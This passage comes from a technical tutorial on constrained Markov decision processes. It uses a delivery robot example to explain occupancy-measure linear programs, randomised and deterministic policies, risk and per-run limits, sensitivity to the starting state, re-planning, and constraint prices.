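For example, suppose the robot works fast until its first breakdown and carefully ever after. The chance that it is still working fast at step t is 0.5^t, so f = 1 + 0.45 + 0.45² + … = 1.82. The flow equations then give w = 0.82 and c = 7.36. A robot without memory that works fast with probability 1.82/(1.82 + 7.36) = 0.198 has the same three counts, and therefore the same expected reward of 62.4 and expected repair cost of 0.82. Their individual runs differ, since the first robot breaks down at most once and the second can break down repeatedly. One robot could meet a limit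 that the other violates only if the limit is on a non-Markovian harm, such as repeated breakdowns in a single run.

### States the plan never visits

If y(s) = 0, the formula for the policy divides zero by zero. The designer can choose any action in that state without changing the expected totals. When the left-hand side of the flow equation is zero, every term on the right must be zero too, so the agent neither starts in s nor arrives there from any state it visits. *Linear Programming Methods* rules out this case by assuming that every state has some chance of being the starting state. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, allow states with y(s) = 0 and let the policy there be arbitrary.

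For a robot in a real building, arbitrary actions are a poor choice even in states with zero expected visits, because the robot may still end up in one if somebody moves it or the transition probabilities are slightly wrong. It makes sense to choose these actions deliberately, for instance by minimizing the expected cost from each such state. Numerical solvers may also return a value such as 0.000000001 where the true visit count is zero. Dividing two such values can give what looks like a valid probability but is only rounding error, so a planner should treat very small visit counts as zero before dividing.

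### Adding the cost limit and the slack

The expected discounted reward is a sum over time of γ^t times the probability of each state and action times its reward. Adding up over time first gives

V(π) = Σ_{s,a} r(s,a) y(s,a), and likewise V_c(π) = Σ_{s,a} c(s,a) y(s,a).

Both are weighted sums of the unknowns, which is the form a linear program accepts. The complete program is therefore

maximise Σ_{s,a} r(s,a) y(s,a)
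subject to the flow equations and y(s,a) ≥ 0,
Σ_{s,a} c(s,a) y(s,a) ≤ d,
Σ_{s,a} r(s,a) y(s,a) ≥ V* − ζ.

This is problem C. Leaving out the last line gives problem A. Leaving out the cost line and minimising the expected cost instead gives problem B. With several kinds of harm, each needs its own cost line.

The slack line contains V*, which the planner does not know at the outset. The procedure therefore takes two passes:

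1. Solve the program with only the flow equations, and record the optimal value V*. Any other method for ordinary MDPs will do as well.
2. Add the cost and slack lines and solve again. If there is no solution, report that the limits conflict. Otherwise divide, π(a|s) = y(s,a)/Σ_{a′} y(s,a′), and fill in the unvisited states.

Miura and colleagues handle k ranked objectives with k such passes, each keeping the limits from all earlier passes. They credit the procedure to Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein.

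The first pass has to be accurate. Miura and colleagues use faster search methods for it that stop within a small tolerance of the optimum, and they note that the final policy may then leave that much of the slack unused. In their experiments, the tolerance was small enough to give the same values as exact linear programming. Rounding V* can also cause worse problems, as the robot example will show.

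All the rewards and costs must share one discount factor, because y already contains it. An owner might instead want to discount earnings but count a broken vase next year as heavily as one today. The planner would then need a separate set of visit counts for each discount factor, and the requirement that all the sets describe the same policy is not linear. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* cites a 2000 result by Eugene Feinberg that with m states and 2m − 1 constraints, each with a different discount factor, even checking whether any policy meets the limits is NP-hard. This means that no known method solves all such problems in reasonable time.

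### Solving the robot's problem

For the robot, the cost line is w ≤ 1.8. Since w = 0.45f, this means at most 4 fast jobs. The flow equation gives c = 10 − 1.45f, so the reward is

10f + 6(10 − 1.45f) = 60 + 1.3f.

Each fast job therefore adds 1.3 to the total, less than the difference of 4 between the two rewards, because it takes time away from careful jobs. Since this gain is positive, the robot should do as many fast jobs as the limit allows, which gives f = 4, c = 4.2, w = 1.8 and a reward of 65.2. The robot should work fast with probability f/(f + c) = 4/8.2 = 0.488 whenever it is Ready.

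| Plan | Fast jobs f | Careful jobs c | Repair cost w | Reward | Probability of "fast" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 6.90 | 0 | 3.10 | 68.97 | 1 |
| Limit of 1.8 | 4 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 65.2 | 0.488 |
| Limit of 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

The limit reduces the reward by 68.97 − 65.2 = 3.77. With a slack of 5, the plan's reward must be at least 63.97, which requires at least 3.05 fast jobs. Anything from 3.05 to 4 fast jobs satisfies both constraints, and the program's solution is 4. With a slack of 3, the reward must be at least 65.97, which requires 4.59 fast jobs and a repair cost of 2.06. This cost exceeds the limit, so the program is infeasible.

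Rounding V* causes a problem if the owner chooses a slack close to the loss. The exact V* is 68.9655…, so a slack of 3.766 requires a reward of at least 65.1995, which the plan with 4 fast jobs meets. With V* rounded to 68.97, the required reward rises to 65.204, and the solver reports that no feasible plan exists.

The best policy also depends on where the robot starts, whereas in an ordinary MDP one policy is best from every state. If the robot starts in Repair with the same limit of 1.8, the first step already costs 1, which leaves 0.8 for later breakdowns. The flow equations become w = 1 + 0.45f and 0.145f + 0.1c = 0.9, and the solution is f = 1.78 and c = 6.42. The robot now works fast with probability 0.217 instead of 0.488. A policy computed for one starting distribution may exceed the limit or leave some of it unused when the robot starts from another. Tercan and Ozay derive bounds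 on how much the best achievable reward can change with the start, so that an engineer can check whether it is worth solving the problem again.

### Curved in the policy, straight in the visit counts

It may seem roundabout to solve for visit counts when the owner wants a policy. The direct route would take the action probabilities as unknowns. For the robot there is only one, the probability p of working fast in Ready. Its expected repair cost is

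4.5p / (1 + 0.45p),

which is a curve. It rises quickly at first and then flattens, because a robot that works fast more often also spends more time in Repair, where it cannot break down again. At p = 1 the cost is 3.10. The limit of 1.8 is 58% of that, so an owner might guess that p = 0.58 meets it. The actual cost at p = 0.58 is 2.07. In visit counts, by contrast, the cost is 0.45f, and 58% of the fast jobs produce 58% of the cost.

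A single curve in one unknown causes no difficulty, but with several states, probabilities multiply and the set of acceptable policies may no longer be convex, so a point on the straight line between two acceptable policies may be unacceptable. Srivastava and colleagues give this as the reason their harm limits are hard to handle in terms of the policy. In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note the same difficulty with the reward, whose value is not concave in the policy. A method that adjusts action probabilities step by step therefore needs a special analysis to guarantee that it finds the optimum.

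In the puddle example, suppose a car turns into a flooded street with probability p and, once there, drives fast with probability q. With γ = 0.9, the expected discounted number of splashes is 0.9pq, and the limit is 0.1. One policy always enters the street but never drives fast there (p = 1, q = 0). Another never enters, but would drive fast if it did (p = 0, q = 1). Neither policy splashes anyone, but averaging their probabilities gives p = q = 0.5 and 0.225 expected discounted splashes, more than twice the limit.

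Averaging the two policies' visit counts gives a different result. Under the first policy the car drives slowly in the street 0.9 times, and under the second it never enters the street. The average is 0.45 slow passes and no fast ones, so the car enters the street half the time, always drives slowly there, and splashes nobody. The second policy would drive fast in the street, but since the car never gets there under that policy, this adds no fast passes to the average.

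The learning algorithm in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) tries many policies, each safe with high probability, then averages their occupancy measures and derives the final policy from the average. Because the limits are linear in the occupancy measure, the average meets every limit that all the individual policies meet. Averaging the policies' action probabilities would not guarantee this.

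The occupancy measures of all policies form a region with flat sides, and each limit cuts it along a flat surface. For the robot, the region is the line segment from (f, c) = (6.90, 0) to (0, 10), with a deterministic policy at each end. The repair limit cuts the segment at (4, 4.2), between the two ends, so the solution mixes the two actions. The division that turns y into π is nonlinear, but the planner does it only after the optimisation.

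The method requires the transition probabilities because they are the coefficients of the flow equations. In *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021) start from the same program but assume that these probabilities are unknown, and estimate the solution from sampled transitions instead of computing it exactly.

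### Which program is the primal?

The dual of a dual is the original program, so either program can be called the primal, and the literature is split. Srivastava and colleagues call the program over visit counts the dual, as do *Linear programming formulation* and Miura and colleagues. Tercan and Ozay call it the primal and the value program the dual. Yu (2019), in *On Linear Programming for Constrained and Unconstrained Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes*, also calls the program over measures the primal. The subtitle of Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* includes the phrase "dual linear program", which there means the dual of the program that yields the policies, whereas in CASP it means the program that yields them.

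It is safer to identify the linear program by its variables. If each variable is indexed by a state and an action, the program is over occupancy measures. If there is one variable per state, possibly with an additional multiplier for each cost limit, the program is over value functions.

Scaling causes more practical trouble. Many authors multiply the occupancy measure by 1 − γ so that its entries add up to 1 and form a probability distribution. The right-hand side of the flow equations then becomes (1 − γ)b0(s′), and the cost limit must be multiplied by the same factor. For the robot, the limit of 1.8 becomes 0.18. *Linear Programming Methods* scales the occupancy measure but not the limit. Using its cost constraint for the robot would put a limit of 1.8 on a quantity that never exceeds 0.31, so the constraint would have no effect. *Linear programming formulation* includes the factor in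 its definition of the occupancy measure but not in its flow equations or cost limit. The cost limit is still correct for that program, but the solutions add up to 1/(1 − γ) instead of 1. Bai and colleagues avoid the problem by including 1 − γ in the values themselves. A quick check for any implementation is to add up the solution's entries, which should total either 1/(1 − γ) or 1, and confirm that the limit uses the same scale.

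### Average rewards, fixed horizons and shortest paths

If the robot works indefinitely and the owner cares about the average reward per step, y(s,a) becomes the long-run share of time that the robot spends taking action a in state s. The discount factor and the starting distribution drop out of the flow equations, and a new equation makes the shares add up to 1:

Σ_a y(s′,a) = Σ_{s,a} T(s,a,s′) y(s,a) for every s′, and Σ_{s,a} y(s,a) = 1.

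For the robot, these constraints reduce to w = 0.5f and 1.5f + c = 1. If it may spend at most 18% of its time in Repair (w ≤ 0.18), the best plan has f = 0.36 and c = 0.46, which gives an average reward of 6.36 per step.

Dropping the starting distribution is safe if the agent can end up in only one recurring set of states, as here. If a building has two wings and the robot can never leave the one it starts in, the program may find a plan that works well only in the other wing. Yu therefore describes the solution as a policy paired with a starting distribution that suits it. For finite problems with separate regions, Yu credits Eric Denardo with a method that avoids this problem by solving a series of such programs on smaller and smaller sets of states.

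For tasks with a fixed number of steps, the best action may depend on how many steps remain. Li and colleagues therefore use a separate set of visit counts for each step, and the flow equations link each step to the next.

Shortest-path problems have no discounting and end when the agent reaches a goal, so y(s,a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s. Miura and colleagues write the flow equations in terms of the flow into and out of each state. Flow in equals flow out in every state except the start and the goals. The flow out of the start exceeds the flow in by 1, and the total flow into the goal states is 1. The cost limits are added as constraints, as before.

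Without discounting, the uniqueness step in the proof can fail. Suppose the building has a loop of corridors that the robot never enters. A flow of five visits around the loop satisfies the equations, because five enter each corridor and five leave, but a flow of fifty satisfies them too. With γ = 0.9, the loop would lose a tenth of its flow at every step, so neither flow would satisfy the equations. If every move has a positive cost, a program that minimises the total cost leaves such loops empty. When some costs are zero or negative, matching solutions to policies takes more care. *Expected total cost criterion for Markov decision processes under constraints* proves that the linear program can still give the correct optimal value in such cases, even if the process may never end.

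## Randomised policies and the meaning of a limit on expected cost

Under a repair limit of 1.8, the delivery robot's optimal policy is to work fast with probability 0.488 whenever it is Ready. It has to randomise because of the cost limit; an ordinary MDP never needs a randomised policy. An owner may well ask whether a safety decision should depend on chance, and what a limit on expected cost guarantees about a single robot.

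### One extra action per binding limit

If the program over visit counts has a solution, it has an optimal corner. At a corner, the number of positive variables is at most the number of constraints that hold exactly, leaving aside the conditions y(s,a) ≥ 0. Suppose the plan visits n states and K limits are binding, meaning that the plan uses them up. Each visited state contributes one flow equation, while the equations of unvisited states reduce to 0 = 0 and don't count. At most n + K visit counts are therefore positive. Every visited state has at least one positive count, because the agent has to take some action there, so there are at most K extra actions across all the states.

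The robot has two states and one binding limit, so at most three counts can be positive. All three are positive here, one for an action in Repair and two for actions in Ready. With thousands of states and two binding limits, a plan still randomises in at most two states. A limit that the plan does not reach adds no randomisation. The slack in problem C is such a limit, unless the user sets it exactly equal to the loss.

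Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, prove the same bound for problems with a countably infinite set of states. They also show that some optimal policy randomises only a limited number of times and is deterministic after a certain step. For the robot, one such plan is to work fast whenever it is Ready in the first seven steps, to work fast with probability 0.917 if it is Ready at the eighth, and to work carefully from the ninth on. This again gives 4 discounted fast jobs, a reward of 65.2 and a repair cost of 1.8, but the robot randomises at most once per run, whereas under the stationary plan it may keep randomising forever.

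### The best plan without a coin

If the robot must always do the same thing in Ready, only careful work meets the limit of 1.8, so the robot earns 60 instead of 65.2.

Most of that loss comes from requiring the policy to stay the same over time, rather than from forbidding randomisation. If the robot works fast for seven steps and carefully from the eighth on, it earns 64.82 without randomising. This leaves enough of the limit for one more fast job at the thirteenth step, which raises the reward to 65.19. The schedule looks odd because it solves a packing problem. Each possible fast job uses part of the limit, and the planner must choose the set of jobs that fills it best.

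Feinberg (2000), in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles*, shows that finding the best deterministic policy under discounted cost limits is NP-hard, because it contains the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a network has a round trip that visits every place exactly once. Suppose a robot moves among n rooms, always taking the same exit from each, and every visit to the first room brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. A robot that returns there every k steps collects a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ^k), which shrinks as k grows. Let the limit be 1/(1 − γⁿ). A robot that returns more often than every n steps exceeds the limit, and one that never returns collects only 1. The robot can reach the limit exactly only by passing through all n rooms before it comes back, so the optimal value equals the limit exactly when such a trip exists. A robot that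 randomises can often reach the same total by mixing shorter trips, which is why the linear program stays easy to solve.

The same difficulty arises with ranked objectives with slack. In a two-path example from Miura and colleagues, with a slack of 0.3, a randomised policy can cut the secondary cost from 1.0 to 0.7, while the only deterministic policy within the slack leaves it at 1.0.

*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives an approximation algorithm for tasks with a fixed number of steps and one limit. It returns a deterministic policy that keeps the limit and earns within a chosen ε of the best deterministic policy. Each state has a demand, the value the policy must still earn from there. Whenever the agent acts, the policy assigns a new demand to each possible next state, and the planner minimises the cost of meeting all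 the demands. Rounding the demands to a grid limits how many the planner must consider. The bound on the running time is polynomial, but it grows with the seventh power of the number of steps and the fifth power of the number of states. For ten steps and 100 states, those two factors alone multiply to 10¹⁷.

With two or more limits, even finding a deterministic policy that satisfies them is NP-hard. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) therefore relaxes the limits instead of the reward. Its algorithm finds a policy that earns at least the constrained optimum and exceeds each limit by at most ε. The algorithm divides the remaining cost budget among the next states, whereas the earlier one divided a required value among them. This was the first polynomial-time guarantee for deterministic policies under several limits on expected cost, and it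 extends to limits on the probability of a high cost. A user who cannot accept any excess can tighten each limit by ε, provided that some policy still meets the tightened limits. But the number of limits appears in the exponent. With two limits, the bound on running time grows with the thirteenth power of the number of steps and the tenth power of the number of states, so the result is currently more useful in theory than in practice.

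Solving the linear program and then always taking the more likely action can break the cost limit. With a limit of 2, the robot works fast with probability 0.556, and rounding this to "always fast" gives a repair cost of 3.10. *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (2026) analyses the related practice of training a controller with random noise and then running it without. If the constrained quantity does not respond linearly to the actions, a controller that meets the constraint with noise may violate it without. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which switching off the noise does lead to the best deterministic policy. Its method suits continuous actions, where an agent can often choose a medium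 speed instead of randomising between fast and slow.

### Chance in safety decisions

McMahan's 2024 paper begins its argument against randomised policies with the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Montenegro and colleagues add that real applications often require deterministic policies for reliability, safety and traceability. These are good reasons, because other drivers need to anticipate the car, engineers need to reproduce failures, and anyone who is hurt deserves a better explanation than chance.

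But a deterministic plan can cause just as much harm. The schedule with fast jobs in steps 1 to 7 and step 13 has an expected repair cost of 1.796, almost the same as the randomised plan's, and the robot chooses every one of those risky jobs deliberately. The owner accepted the harm by setting a limit above zero. Banning randomisation can even increase harm, as in Miura and colleagues' example. Engineers can also make a randomised run traceable by recording the random numbers and replaying it.

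The objection seems strongest where people nearby have to predict what the agent will do, and weak where the random choice only decides which delivery the robot hurries. If a single deliberate harm would be unacceptable, the right limit is zero, and the planner then doesn't need to randomise. When costs are never negative, a limit of zero rules out every action that could lead to harm. This leaves an ordinary MDP, which has a deterministic optimal policy. Srivastava and colleagues used limits of zero in their main experiments, so they didn't need randomisation there.

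### Three plans with the same expected harm

A limit on expected cost constrains an average over many runs. Suppose the owner tosses a coin only once, before the robot starts. With probability 0.58 the robot always works fast, and otherwise it always works carefully. The expected reward is 0.58 × 68.97 + 0.42 × 60 = 65.2 and the expected repair cost is 0.58 × 3.10 = 1.8, exactly as before. (Tossing the 0.58 coin at every job would exceed the limit.)

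Suppose again that the robot retires with probability 0.1 after every step. All three plans then average 1.8 repairs before retirement, but they distribute the repairs very differently across individual runs.

| Plan | At least one repair | Six or more repairs | Average in the worst tenth of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at every job (0.488) | 69% | 6% | 6.6 |
| One coin at the start (0.58) | 47% | 10% | 8.9 |
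| Fast for seven steps, coin at the eighth | 82% | 0% | 3.8 |

With a single coin flip at the start, more than half of the robots never break down, and the rest break down often. With the schedule, most robots break down at least once, but none more than four times.

All three plans have the same visit counts: 4 fast jobs, 4.2 careful jobs and 1.8 steps in Repair. Therefore, either all three satisfy a constraint on visit counts in the robot's two states, or none does. An owner who cares about how the plans differ needs another kind of limit, and usually a larger set of states.

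### Limits on what happens in a single run

The probability of harm is easiest to limit when harm ends the run. A run can then contain at most one harm, so without discounting the expected number of harms equals the probability of harm. Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2021), in *Safe Dynamic Programming*, study a process that stops when it reaches either a target or a forbidden set. The probability of ending in the forbidden set is linear in y, because it is the sum over all states of the expected number of visits to each state times the probability of entering the forbidden set from that state in one step.

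If the run continues after a harm, the planner can add a yes/no flag to the state and count only the first harm towards the cost, which doubles the number of states. Even without the flag, the probability of at least one harm cannot exceed the expected undiscounted number of harms. A limit of 0.1 on that number therefore keeps the probability at or below 0.1, but a limit of 1.8 guarantees nothing about the probability.

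To limit the probability that the total cost passes some threshold, the planner has to keep a running total in the state. McMahan (2025) then assigns a cost of 1 at the end of every run whose total passes the threshold, so the expected value of this new cost equals the probability of passing it. To limit the chance of six or more repairs, the robot needs a counter from 0 to 6, which multiplies the number of states by seven. If costs take many fractional values, the running total can take too many values to list, and the planner has to round it.

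A limit on every run is stricter than a limit on expected cost. To enforce it, the planner includes the running total in the state and removes every action that might push the total over the threshold. If the owner allows at most two repairs in any run, the robot works fast until its second breakdown and carefully after that. It earns 64.10, only 1.10 less than under the limit of 1.8 on expected cost.

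Randomising brings no benefit under this kind of limit. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* explains that mixing a safe action with an unsafe one can bring the average cost within the limit, but the agent still breaks the limit whenever it takes the unsafe action. Every action in the mixture must therefore be safe by itself, and the best of these actions gives at least as much reward as the mixture.

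In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu (2023) require the limit to hold at every moment of every run. This matters if costs can be negative, as when a car refuels, because a car that runs out of fuel halfway cannot reach a filling station further on. They also study policies that may exceed the limit by a small amount, because finding a policy that always stays within it can be hard.

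Ross and Varadarajan (1989), in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, compare a limit on the expected long-run average with a limit that each run's long-run average must meet with probability one. The two are equivalent for certain classes of problems but lead to different policies in many others. Suppose the robot may spend 18% of its time in Repair. If it chooses at the start, with probability 0.54, to work fast forever, it meets the expected limit, but in each run it spends either a third of its time in Repair or none. If it instead tosses a coin at every job, it spends 18% of its time in Repair in practically every long run.

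Limiting the worst outcomes is harder. The usual measure is conditional value-at-risk, the average cost over, say, the worst tenth of runs. *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes* (Haskell and Jain, 2018) cites earlier work arguing that programs over visit counts cannot handle a limit on this measure for the total cost. The paper instead considers how far the reward of a single step falls short of various levels, and requires the average shortfall at each level to be no larger than a benchmark's. These limits are linear in y because each shortfall depends only on the current state and action. For the same reason, they cannot distinguish the robot's three plans.

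A counter helps here too. The robot counts its repairs up to a fixed number z. The average over the worst tenth of runs is at most z plus ten times the expected number of repairs after the z-th, and it equals this bound for the z that minimises the bound. For a given z, a limit on the bound is a linear constraint, so the planner can solve one program for each plausible z and keep the best plan.

| What the owner limits | Linear in y? |
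|---|---|
| Expected total cost | Yes |
| Probability of at least one harm | Yes if harm ends the run; otherwise after adding a flag |
| Probability that the total passes a threshold | After adding a running total |
| Total in every run | After adding a running total and removing unsafe actions |
| Average over the worst runs | After adding a counter, with one program for each z |

### Late harm counts for less

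The harm limits in CASP apply to discounted harm, so a harm late in the task uses up less of the limit. With γ = 0.99, a harm at step 30 counts as 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74. If harm can occur only at that step, a limit of 0.1 allows a probability of 0.1/0.74 ≈ 0.135. At step 100, the same limit allows a probability of 0.27. A planner can therefore accept a higher probability of harm when the benefit comes early and the harm comes late, as when a robot skips maintenance.

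If the robot really has a 1% chance of retiring after each step, these weights are correct, because a retired robot does no harm. But the designer usually chose γ for the task reward and had no reason to care less about harm at step 100. A limit of zero avoids the problem because a discounted sum of non-negative terms is zero only if every term is zero.

If no run lasts longer than T steps, multiplying a positive limit by γ^T guarantees that the undiscounted expected number of harms stays within the original limit. With T = 30, the user would enter 0.074 instead of 0.1. This correction is too strict for early harms, which discounting barely reduces.

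Giving harm its own discount factor would be more precise, but the problem would no longer be a single linear program. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* (Feinberg and Shwartz, 1995) shows that if some policy meets the limits, there is still an optimal policy that, from a certain step onward, is deterministic and does not change.

The planner can also drop discounting. For tasks that end, it can use the undiscounted visit counts of a shortest-path problem. For systems that run indefinitely, *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs* (Omidi, Petrik and colleagues, 2025) converts the safety objective into an ordinary average-reward problem. This can work because, if every safe state earns 1 per step and unsafe states earn 0 and are impossible to leave, the long-run average reward is the probability of staying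 safe forever.

### The limit depends on the start

The expected cost is also an average over starting states. If the robot starts in one of two buildings with equal probability, a plan with no repairs in one building and three in the other averages 1.5 repairs, which meets the limit of 1.8.

If the robot follows the plan for Ready but starts in Repair, it incurs a cost of 1 immediately and an expected 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62 afterwards, and the total of 2.62 breaks the limit. Tercan and Ozay show the same effect in a simulated pendulum that a motor must balance upright above water, with limits on time under water and on torque. A policy planned for an upright start needs little torque on average, so it can use a lot in the positions it rarely reaches and still meet the limit. From most other starting distributions, it breaks the torque limit.

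To measure this, they drew 100 random starting distributions and estimated how often each policy would keep both limits and earn within 0.01 of the optimum. The policy planned for an upright start did so in 26% of cases, the one for a hanging start in 1%, and the one for a start spread evenly over all states in 51%. The last two kept the limits for more of the starting distributions but sometimes used too little torque. If a designer does not know where the agent will start, planning for an even spread seems a better default than planning for the most convenient position.

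Tercan and Ozay's best bound for a new start reuses the solution for the old one. In the robot example, loosening the repair limit by 1 would add 1.3/0.45 = 2.89 to the reward at the optimum. Subtracting 2.89 from the reward for every repair makes Ready worth 60 and Repair worth 0.9 × 60 − 2.89 = 51.1. Adding back 2.89 times the limit of 1.8, which is 5.2, gives an upper bound of 56.3 for a start in Repair. In this case, the bound is exactly what the best plan from Repair earns. In 100 randomly generated problems with 100 states each, the bound's median error stayed below 0.3%, even for starting distributions far from the original.

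### Re-planning midway

In an ordinary MDP, the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal from any state the agent reaches. This is Bellman's principle, and *On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) showed that it can fail under limits on expected visits. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) works through Haviv's example. With probability 0.5, a process enters a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise the agent chooses between option a, which earns $10 per step and spends 5% of the time in bad states, and option b, which earns $20 per step and spends 10%. The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%.

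When the agent plans from the start, option a gives 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5%, which just meets the limit, while option b gives 15%, which exceeds it. The agent therefore plans to choose a. But once it reaches the choice, the region with 20% is no longer possible. If it solves the problem again with the same limit, b is allowed and earns twice as much as a.

Chong and colleagues resolve the conflict by adjusting the limit. The other branch uses 10 of the 12.5 percentage points, leaving 2.5 for the agent's branch. That branch has probability 0.5, so the limit becomes 2.5/0.5 = 5% once the agent is in it, and the agent still chooses a. The same correction works for the delivery robot. Starting in Repair with a limit of 1.8, the robot plans to work fast with probability 0.217. One step later it is in Ready, where a fresh plan with a limit of 1.8 would raise this probability to 0.488. Planning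 with the remaining limit instead, (1.8 − 1)/0.9 = 0.89, keeps it at 0.217.

The planner carries over an amount that depends on expected costs, not on the costs the agent actually incurs. Under the plan from Ready, the robot keeps working fast with probability 0.488 however often it breaks down. An owner who thinks of the limit as a fixed budget that repairs use up would expect the robot to become more careful after each one.

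An expected limit can also become far too loose in unlikely situations. In another example from Chong and colleagues, a person wants to spend at most 30% of the time broke. If they have a 5% chance of winning the lottery and would be broke only 20% of the time without winning, the limit left for the winning branch is 30% + 19 × 10% = 220%. A limit above 100% has no effect, so the optimal plan is to squander the prize.

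Haviv preferred a limit on every run. This rules out wasting the prize, but it leaves no feasible policy in his example, because half of all runs enter the region with 20% bad time. Chong and colleagues suggest limiting only what a decision can still affect, which would permit option b. The overall share of bad time would then be 15%, and someone who cares about the total would have reason to object. If the limit is a budget for the whole task, a planner that re-solves midway must carry over what is left of it. If each situation should meet the standard on its own, the designer should write a separate limit for each one into the program from the start.

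## Constraint prices and methods for large problems

A linear programming solver returns a multiplier for each constraint along with the visit counts. When the delivery robot's repair limit is 1.8, the limit's multiplier is 2.89, meaning that reward rises at a rate of 2.89 per extra repair allowed. Several methods search for these multipliers when a problem is too large for the full linear program.

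### Charging for harm instead of limiting it

Suppose the owner drops the limit and charges the robot a price λ for each repair, but gives it a credit of λd for the repairs that the limit would have allowed. The robot's total is then the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = V(π) − λ(V_c(π) − d).

For a fixed λ the credit is a constant, so maximising L means solving an ordinary MDP with the reward r(s,a) − λc(s,a). A robot that does f fast jobs earns 60 + 1.3f and needs 0.45f repairs, which gives

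L = 60 + (1.3 − 0.45λ)f + 1.8λ.

For a policy within the limit, the penalty in L is no larger than the credit, so L is at least the policy's reward. The highest L over all policies is therefore an upper bound on the reward of any policy within the limit. At λ = 1 the bound is 67.7, reached by always working fast, and at λ = 5 it is 69, reached by always working carefully. The lowest bound is 65.2, at λ = 1.3/0.45 = 2.89, where the term in f vanishes and every policy has the same L. The best policy within the limit earns exactly 65.2. The lowest bound equals the constrained optimum in every finite problem where some policy meets the limits, because the two are the optimal values of a linear program and its dual.

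The solver finds the price and the state values together. Adding a cost limit to the program over visit counts adds one variable, λ, to the program over state values:

minimise Σ_s b0(s) V(s) + λd
subject to V(s) ≥ r(s,a) − λc(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} T(s,a,s′) V(s′) for every s and a, and λ ≥ 0.

With the state values at the optimum, 60 for Ready and 51.11 for Repair, the two actions in Ready have the same value:

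careful: 6 + 0.9 × 60 = 60
fast: 10 + 0.45 × 60 + 0.45 × 51.11 = 60.

By complementary slackness, an optimal plan takes an action only if no other action in that state is better at the optimal price. The robot needs both actions to use exactly 1.8 repairs, so the two must be equally good at that price. The plan must also use up any limit with a positive price, so the mixture satisfies 0.45f = 1.8, which gives f = 4.

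### Reading the prices

A constraint's price is the reward gained per unit increase in the limit, and it holds only over a certain range. Raising the robot's limit from 1.8 to 2 adds 0.2 × 2.89 = 0.58 to the reward. Raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 0.30, because the robot already works fast all the time at a limit of 3.10 and gains nothing beyond that. In larger problems the price falls in steps as the limit loosens, since the optimal plan first allows the harms that bring the most reward per unit.

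Problem B minimises harm within a slack on the task, so the exchange rate is inverted. One more unit of slack reduces the minimum number of repairs by 1/2.89 = 0.35. The robot can get down to 2.06 repairs with a slack of 3, and to 1.37 with a slack of 5.

As before, the slack in problem C has a price of zero unless it binds. If the user sets the slack exactly equal to the loss, the prices are not unique. The solver may then return a price of 0 for the slack and 2.89 for the repair limit, or 1 and 5.78, or many other pairs, so a positive price on the slack is no reason to raise it.

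Ding and colleagues show that any policy that stays strictly within the limit gives an upper bound on the price. The bound is the reward the policy gives up, compared with the constrained optimum, divided by its margin below the limit. A robot that always works carefully gives up 5.2 and has a margin of 1.8, so the bound is 2.89, which here equals the price. Before solving the constrained problem, the planner can use V* in place of the constrained optimum, which gives a looser bound of 4.98. If even the safest policy only just meets the limit, the bound is very large, and the price may be too.

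### When the limits conflict

With a limit of 1.8 and a slack of 3, the solver reports that the program is infeasible and returns no plan. Many solvers can also prove this by returning weights that combine the constraints into a contradiction. For the robot, multiplying the repair limit 0.45f ≤ 1.8 by 2.89 gives 1.3f ≤ 5.2, so the reward cannot exceed 65.2. The slack constraint requires at least 65.97, which is 0.77 higher. If a limit has a weight of zero, the contradiction holds without it, so loosening that limit alone will not make the program feasible.

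The weights show which limits conflict, but not which one the owner should loosen. Solving problems A and B separately shows that either the slack must rise to 3.77 or the limit must rise to 2.06.

A program can choose which limit to loosen by letting the plan exceed every limit and minimising the total excess, but the result depends on the units. The robot's plan needs either 0.26 more repairs or 0.77 more slack, so the program would loosen the repair limit. If the owner counted repairs in hundredths, the plan would need either 26 more units of repair or 0.77 more slack, and the program would allow more slack instead.

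With several kinds of harm, the planner can first check each limit against the policy that minimizes that harm. Ding and colleagues note that finding this policy only requires solving an ordinary MDP. If every limit is achievable alone, the planner can remove the limits one at a time and see when the program becomes feasible.

### Setting the price by hand

Replacing the limit with a penalty per repair cannot produce the plan the robot's owner wants, which has 1.8 repairs. The best policy is to work fast all the time, with 3.10 repairs, if the price is below 1.3/0.45, and to work carefully all the time, with none, if it is above. At exactly 1.3/0.45, every policy is equally good, so the penalised problem gives no reason to choose the owner's plan. Rounding the price to 2.89 makes it slightly too high, and the robot works carefully all the time.

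Ding and colleagues use the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that a fixed price, even the optimal one, can replace the constraint. A larger problem has more policies between the extremes, so changing the price moves the solution in more, smaller jumps. But a limit will usually fall between two of these policies, and with several limits the designer would have to find several critical prices at once.

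As with the rug, the right penalty changes with the task. If the pay for a fast job rises from 10 to 11, the critical price rises from 2.89 to 5.11, and a robot with a penalty of 3 switches from making no repairs to making 3.10.

### Building only the part of the program that matters

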